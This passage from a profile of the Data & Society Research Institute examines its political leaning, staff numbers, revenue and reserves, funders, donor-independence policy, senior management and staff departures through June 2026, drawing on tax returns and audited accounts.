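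It is fair to call the institute "left-of-center". Its current strategy focuses on workers' power, racial justice and "structural fights for equity", and in it the institute warns of "escalating authoritarian impulses" in American politics. The institute says it chooses its projects and publishes its findings "without political or financial influence". That claim is about who controls the research, so an organisation with political aims of its own can still meet it.

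## Size, funding and changes of staff since 2017

The institute's staff grew from 22 employees in 2016 to about 45 in 2024, but by June 2026 its staff directory listed only 26 people. Its net assets have stayed near $10 million since 2020. Donors now restrict the use of almost two-thirds of that money, so the institute has less to spend at its own discretion.

### Staff numbers

The available figures come from different kinds of count.

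| Date | Staff | Kind of count |
|---|---|---|
| Year ending May 2016 | 22 | Employees on the Form 990 |
| October 2022 | About 40 | The institute's own figure |
| September 2024 | About 45 | Full-time staff, according to the anniversary programme |
| Mid-2025 | 43 | Names on the staff page |
| June 2026 | 26 | Names in the staff directory |

The first figure is from Siviq's *Data & Society Research Institute Inc*, an online copy of the tax return. The working hours on that return are not reliable. It lists Haven as working zero hours a week, although she had been director of programs since February 2016. It lists boyd as working one hour, which would be evidence that she was not running the staff if the hours were more reliable.

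There is no headcount for 2017, the year of Haven's appointment, but it can be roughly estimated from the payroll. Salaries rose from $1.32 million in the year ending May 2016 to $1.74 million a year later, according to ProPublica. If average pay stayed the same, the institute had just under 30 employees when Haven took over. The next return lists zero employees, although the institute spent $3.39 million on pay and benefits that year, according to a summary by the donation website Daffy. This may be because organisations that employ people through an outside payroll firm sometimes enter zero.

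The institute also came to rely much more on its own employees. In the year ending May 2016, salaries made up 36% of its spending, while consultants, fellows and subcontractors made up 29%. By the year ending May 2025, the shares were 69% and 5%, according to Data & Society's audited accounts, *Financial Statements* (2026). Employees probably now do some of the work that outsiders did in 2016, so the growth in headcount exaggerates the growth in the institute's capacity. The institute began with twelve fellows, but its latest accounts record no separate spending on fellows, though it held $322,750 that donors had given for a fellowship.

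### Revenue, spending and reserves

The institute's financial year ends on 31 May, so 2025 in this table means the year ending May 2025. The figures, in millions of dollars, are from its Form 990s.

| Financial year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 4.90 | 3.69 | 4.00 |
| 2017 | 4.78 | 4.01 | 4.78 |
| 2018 | 7.18 | 5.15 | 8.32 |
| 2020 | 6.46 | 5.68 | 10.27 |
| 2021 | 6.19 | 4.71 | 11.75 |
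| 2022 | 3.29 | 5.25 | 9.79 |
| 2023 | 5.89 | 5.48 | 10.19 |
| 2024 | 5.86 | 5.94 | 10.11 |
| 2025 | 6.61 | 6.67 | 10.05 |

The 2020 figures in InfluenceWatch's *Data & Society*, the critical profile, match the return for that year.

Spending rose by two-thirds between 2017 and 2025. US consumer prices rose by about 30% in that time, so the real increase was closer to a quarter. Most of the growth came early in Haven's tenure, and spending had reached $5.70 million by 2019. Spending had grown faster before her appointment, more than doubling between 2015 and 2017, although she managed part of that expansion as director of programs.

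A single year's revenue is a poor measure of the institute's size because of how nonprofits record grants. If a foundation promises $900,000 over three years without conditions, the institute counts nearly all of it as revenue in the year of the promise, after a small discount for later payments. It counts almost nothing from that grant in the next two years, even as the money arrives and staff spend it. If the grant is conditional, the institute records no revenue from it until it has substantially met the condition.

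This probably explains much of the apparent collapse in 2022, when revenue fell by almost half and the institute spent nearly $2 million more than it recorded as income. Data & Society's *Funder List* names nine funders for calendar year 2021, and seven of them made grants that ran into 2022 or 2023. Any of these grants that the institute recorded before June 2021 raised revenue for the 2021 financial year and left less to record in the next.

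Data & Society ran a surplus of about $407,000 the following year. Its 2023 return shows $707,575 in government grants, according to the nonprofit data site Intellispect. Almost all of that must be a pandemic loan of $705,548 that the federal government approved for forgiveness in December 2022. Without it, the organization would have run a deficit of about $298,000.

The institute's cash fell from $7.67 million to $5.08 million in 2025, although revenue and spending almost balanced. Most of the drop came from a $2.34 million increase in promised money that had not yet arrived. By May 2025 donors owed the institute $4.85 million, most of it due within twelve months.

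More worryingly, net assets without donor restrictions fell from $7.51 million in May 2023 to $3.64 million in May 2025, while restricted assets grew by almost the same amount. Some of those restrictions are loose, since $2.47 million was just for running the institute in later years. Even so, the money available for general spending over the next year would have covered about seven months at the 2025 rate, down from eleven months a year earlier. The auditors gave the accounts a clean opinion and raised no doubt about the institute's ability to keep operating.

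### Who pays

Private foundations provide most of the money, as they did in 2017. Data & Society named 18 supporters in its annual report for 2017–2018, including Microsoft, the federal National Science Foundation (NSF) and OSF, where Haven used to work. Ten of the 18, including the NSF, OSF and the Ford, MacArthur and Knight foundations, are also among the 23 supporters in its report for 2025.

The most notable former funder is Microsoft, which paid for the institute's founding in 2013 and made its last grant in 2017, according to Data & Society's *Statement on Organizational Independence and Gift Acceptance* (2023). Haven was appointed the same year, but the statement does not connect the two events or explain why the funding ended. The institute still had ties to the company after the grants ended, because boyd continued to work for Microsoft and lead the board for another five years.

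The institute still receives technology money after losing Microsoft's support. The Omidyar Network, Luminate, Craig Newmark Philanthropies and the Hewlett and Packard foundations all got their wealth from founders of technology companies. The 2025 supporters also include a technology ethics lab that the University of Notre Dame runs with IBM. A foundation built on an old computer fortune is less likely than a company to care about a critical report on that company's products, but these donors still have ties to the industry.

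OSF, Haven's former employer, has funded the institute since 2014, two years before she joined, so her move did not create that relationship. It is unclear whether she had any part in OSF's early grants. The MacArthur Foundation has a similar connection through its president, John Palfrey, who sat on the institute's board from 2013 to 2017, but the foundation was already a funder in 2014. The funder list does not give grant sizes, so it is impossible to tell how much either foundation matters to the budget.

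Three donors, whom the accounts do not name, provided about 64% of revenue in the 2025 financial year, up from 46% the year before. Part of the increase may again come from the way the institute records grants, because one large multi-year pledge can make up much of the revenue for the year in which the donor makes it. But even at 46%, the institute would struggle to replace one of the three quickly.

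### Independence from funders

Data & Society said in its 2017–2018 annual report that it refuses money that would affect its ability to work "free of external interference". The same sentence is still in its *Our Supporters*, along with a promise to "fiercely protect" researchers' independence.

In 2023 the institute acknowledged more openly that relying on donations carries "risks to the integrity and independence of our work", and described the gift acceptance policy it had adopted in January 2020. Under the policy, staff review a prospective donor's ethics, the other groups it supports, its commitment to diversity and the conditions it wants to attach. The institute turns down donors whose reputation or actions clearly conflict with its values. It names funders who give more than $10,000 and publishes its tax returns and audited accounts.

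Data & Society says it does not accept anonymous donations, yet its funder list includes an "Anonymous" entry for 2022. The policy lets donors stay anonymous to the public if the institute knows who they are, so outsiders can't check these donors for conflicts of interest.

The policy is a reasonable defence against a donor who wants to change a report, but it does less to reduce the risk that an institute will choose subjects it expects foundations to fund. The accounts show $6.41 million in restricted funds in May 2025, of which about $2 million was for particular programs and activities, such as labour, health and climate. The rest was for "research capacity" and future operations, which seems to leave the choice of subjects largely to the institute.

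InfluenceWatch objects to the funders' politics and describes most of the funders as "left-leaning", a label that fits some, such as OSF, better than others. Their politics do not show that they shaped the institute's conclusions, since foundations also look for organisations that already agree with them. Better evidence would be a project that the institute dropped or softened after a funder objected, but InfluenceWatch does not cite one.

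### Senior management and remote work

Haven now has a larger management team than boyd had in 2017. Stacy Abder, who ran finance and administration when Haven took over, then served as chief operations officer until September 2019. The next two returns list no equivalent. Nicole Lee appears as chief operating officer on the 2023 return, and by 2025 she was also chief financial officer. In the combined post she oversees the budget and daily operations and reports to Haven, much as the director of finance and administration was to report to boyd in 2017.

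Ania Calderon, managing director for strategy and engagement, oversees events, partnerships and the institute's wider network. She first appears on the 2025 return, with pay of $162,431. Form 990s report pay for the calendar year that ends during the financial year, so she probably worked there for most or all of 2024. Data & Society's June 2026 directory lists six senior leaders: Haven, Lee, Calderon, and the heads of research, communications and fundraising. Only one of the six works mainly on research. Haven's pay rose from $161,930 on the 2017 return, before her promotion, to $209,102 on the 2025 return, roughly in line with inflation.

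The institute has also become remote-first. In September 2024 Data & Society described its staff as working "across the United States". Its spending on premises fell from $302,724 in the 2016 financial year, when it had a floor of a building in Manhattan, to $19,023 in 2023. The pandemic is the likely reason. The institute still has some office space, and spent $75,432 on rent in 2025, which was less than its 2016 spending by about two average salaries.

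### Directors of research

Three people have served as director of research since the institute created the post in 2018. Sareeta Amrute started in January 2019. The 2022 tax return lists her as principal researcher and director of a program on race and technology, so she stayed at the institute for a time after leaving the post.

Jenna Burrell succeeded her. The 2023 return lists Burrell as director of research with pay of $136,429, which means she was working there in 2022, and she still had the title when she and Haven answered the AI pause letter in 2023. The 2024 return, which covers pay in 2023, does not list her, though it includes employees who earned as little as $115,360. If her salary had not changed, she must have left before the end of 2023.

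Alice Marwick took over in September 2024. She had co-written the institute's 2017 report on media manipulation and later advised the institute while teaching at the University of North Carolina. There was probably a gap of about a year between Burrell and Marwick. Patrick Davison, the associate director of research, may have stood in during that time, as he was on the senior leadership team in September 2024.

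### Departures and the smaller staff of 2026

Like Burrell, Amrute and the health program's director, Amanda Lenhart, were among the best-paid employees on the 2023 return and absent from the next one. The institute seems to have lost three of its most senior researchers within about a year, though they may only have reduced their hours. Joan Donovan, who led research on media manipulation in 2017–2018, had also left by 2025. The institute's staff lists do not record where people went.

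A larger change came between 2025 and June 2026. An older version of Data & Society's staff page, *People*, dates from between March and September 2025, since it shows Michelle Miller on the board but not Felicia Wong, who joined later. Of the 43 employees it lists, 18 are missing from the June 2026 directory. The only name added is Marwick, who was already director of research but was not listed on the older page.

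Three of the people no longer in the directory led programs. Jacob Metcalf directed AI on the Ground, which Ranjit Singh now runs. Charley Johnson directed the Public Technology Leadership Collaborative, and Becca Ricks, formerly its community manager, now leads it as project director. Tamara Kneese directed the climate program, for which the directory lists no successor. Four other researchers and policy analysts are no longer listed: Anuli Akanegbu, Joan Mukogosi, Melinda Sebastian and Emnet Tafesse.

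The directory may be incomplete, because it has no section for human resources and lists only one fundraiser, the director of development. But only five of the 18 people missing from it worked in human resources, fundraising or grant administration. If all five still work at the institute, it has about 31 employees, over a quarter fewer than on the older list.

There is no known public explanation, nor any known report of layoffs or a union campaign. Money is a plausible cause, since payroll rose 13% in the 2025 financial year while unrestricted reserves fell by $2 million. Lost federal grants are unlikely to be the main reason, because government grants brought in only $70,707 in 2025, about 1% of revenue. The accounts for the year ending May 2026 should show whether the institute cut its payroll.

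The audited accounts mention one dispute with a former employee, a legal claim against the institute that management learned of on 9 April 2026. Management could not yet tell whether the claim would lead to a loss, and expected insurance to cover any cost. The accounts do not identify the employee or the subject of the claim, so the claim is not evidence of layoffs.
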